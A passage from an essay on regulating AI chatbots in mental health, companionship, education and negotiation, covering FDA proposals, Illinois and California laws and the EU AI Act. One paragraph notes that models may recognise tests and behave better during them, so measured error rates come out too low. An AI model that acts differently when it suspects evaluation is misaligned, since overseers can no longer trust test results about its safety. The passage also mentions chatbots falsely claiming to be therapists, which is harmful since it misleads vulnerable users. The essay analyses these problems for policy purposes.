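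The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has gone furthest towards a general scheme, though only as a proposal. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to MedTech Dive, the paper suggests a "competency-based assessment" inspired by the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors undergo. Supervision and reporting should transfer well to AI, but exams may not, because they have the same construct validity problem as children's tests.

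According to the law firm Covington (2026), the paper would rate risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which is the formula's severity. Neither dimension accounts for how many people will rely on the device or how often they will miss its mistakes. The paper does seem to acknowledge the problem, since Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are worse at recognising errors.

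In all tests before release, the model may also detect that it is being tested. Some models have stated during tests that they suspected they were being evaluated. This suspicion does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it makes the model behave better, the measured error rate will be too low. If the newer version's real error rate were 8 per cent instead of 4, its net benefit would drop from 4,800 points to 1,600.

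Staged release avoids some of these problems. A company can start with a few hundred users and human supervision, then compare the model's replies to real messages with its replies to test messages on the same subjects. If the replies to real messages are worse, the company shouldn't use the test results to justify expanding.

The FDA already runs something similar, the TEMPO pilot, in which a manufacturer can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while it collects data on how its device performs with real patients. The pilot can include devices for depression. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes Limbic's part, in which a voice agent gives people on Medicare 20-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, overseen by clinicians. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* notes that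 Limbic has published seven peer-reviewed papers, but that the public record doesn't show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed.

### What the law regulates now

A law can regulate what a company claims about a system, the role the system plays, or the outcome for the people who use it. Illinois mainly regulates the role. Its *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping records, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make its own therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

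The ban on detecting mental states comes close to banning models from using theory of mind. Read literally, it would stop a therapist from having a model search a client's messages for hints of suicide that she had missed. Yet the Act exempts public self-help materials that do not "purport to offer therapy", and a general chatbot that comforts people at length without calling it therapy may well fall outside the Act. For the companies that run such chatbots, the law may in effect regulate only what they claim to offer.

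California allows companion chatbots but regulates how they behave. SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would think it was. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

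From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. This number is a poor measure of safety, because a chatbot could make many referrals, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did in Adam Raine's case, and still give terrible advice in between.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept from children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. He objected that the bill might amount to banning children from using conversational bots at all (DLA Piper, 2025). In September 2026 he signed another bill on children and chatbots, SB 1119, named after Raine. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

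The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires several of the kinds of evidence in the table. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, operators must assess its risks to children. Operators that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. All operators must also give outsiders a way to report incidents. Independent audits must begin by 2029, though companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032.

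SB 1119 also addresses apparent competence more directly than the other laws here. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support, or claiming that it understands a child because of their special relationship. A chatbot can seem to understand without claiming to, so the limit on flattery may matter more than the limit on those claims.

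Most of these duties start in July 2027. The same law deletes SB 243's existing duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. If the deletion takes effect on the usual date, 1 January 2027, there may be six months in which neither set of duties applies.

The FDA has no specific rules for generative mental health devices yet. Its August paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments on it closed in October. According to MedTech Dive, the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but its parent department says none of them use generative AI. Innolitics mentions an FDA-cleared device from UpDoc with a voice agent that talks to patients, but the AI has only a limited role. The FDA lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing.

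General chatbots are outside the FDA's remit, no matter how many people confide in them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the paper's two-dimensional approach to risk but insists that "device" should not include tools outside the legal definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Based on the figures for public use, his proposal would reach far more people in distress than any rule limited to medical products.

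The EU AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if schools use them to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education they should receive or watch for cheating in tests. A tutor that marks answers and uses the marks to choose the next lesson probably counts as high-risk, while one that only explains fractions on request may not. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, human oversight and reporting serious incidents. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed an amendment that postpones the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

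Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices. If a pupil types "there's no point", an AI tutor may therefore infer from those words that he is discouraged, but it may not infer this from his facial expression.

| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Does it cover negotiating agents? |
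|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | The role, and the claim to offer therapy | No |
| California, SB 243 | The claim to be human, and conduct around suicide; injured users can sue | No; it exempts bots used only for customer service or business operations |
| California, SB 1119 | Claims and conduct towards children; harmed children can sue | Only if the agent is also a companion |
| US FDA | The role, if the product is a medical device | No |
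| EU AI Act, education | The role | Not under the education rules |

None of these rules sets a standard for how well an agent must negotiate or how loyal it must be to its client. A separate part of the EU Act requires systems that deal directly with people to disclose that they are AI, which would cover an agent that haggles with a human seller. Ordinary contract and consumer law still applies to the deals, but a client who doesn't know she got a bad price is unlikely to use it.

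### Bar the role, supervise it or disclose it

The case for barring language models from a role is strongest where mistakes are severe and people have better alternatives. A ban also stops companies from claiming a profession's authority for their chatbots. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Such claims probably increase reliance without making any reply more accurate, so users lose very little if the claims are banned.

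Banning AI therapists can backfire. Limbic's agent delivers therapy supervised by licensed clinicians, which Illinois law appears to forbid, while general chatbots with no clinician may continue to operate there. If clients switch to those chatbots, the ban removes the supervision without removing the risk. Supporters of the ban could reply that fewer people will use chatbots for serious problems if companies can't sell them as therapists. Researchers could check this by comparing chatbot use and crisis visits in Illinois with those in similar states.

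Supervision reduces the share of errors that go unnoticed. To bring the newer version's harmful errors down from 288 to 100, supervisors would have to catch about 65 per cent of those that users miss. Clinicians who read a random tenth of the conversations could catch only about a tenth of these errors. They could catch more by reading the conversations that software flags as risky, but then they depend on the software to recognise hints.

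Even clinicians who read every conversation, as Therabot's did, may miss harmful replies. The doctors who rated SIM-VAIL's conversations agreed only modestly about which replies were concerning, and a fluent reply may reassure a tired supervisor as easily as a client. Full supervision also takes up clinicians' time, which is already scarce. It makes most sense at the start of a release and for high-risk clients, and can be reduced later if the results justify it.

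Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but the evidence on trust gives little reason to expect a notice that says "I am an AI" to help much. Most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed confided in a chatbot knowing what it was, and in Xu's study, introducing a chatbot as a machine raised its ratings.

A notice that did make people rely on the chatbot much less could also be a mistake. Reliance on the newer version would have to fall from 80 to about 28 per cent to bring its harmful errors down to 100. Each reply that people rely on is worth 0.6 points on average, so that fall would cut the net benefit from 4,800 points to about 1,670. A good warning would make people doubt the incorrect replies in particular. "This tutor often misreads diagrams" might do that, and so might a chatbot that labels its uncertain replies.

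Disclosure may be enough for a pupil practising fractions, whose teacher will see the mistakes within a week. For someone with severe depression, an unnoticed error could do enough harm to justify supervision by a clinician, at least until a trial has compared the service with what that person would otherwise get. A negotiator's client could approve each deal herself, but she would need something to compare it with, such as the price another agent got for the same item.
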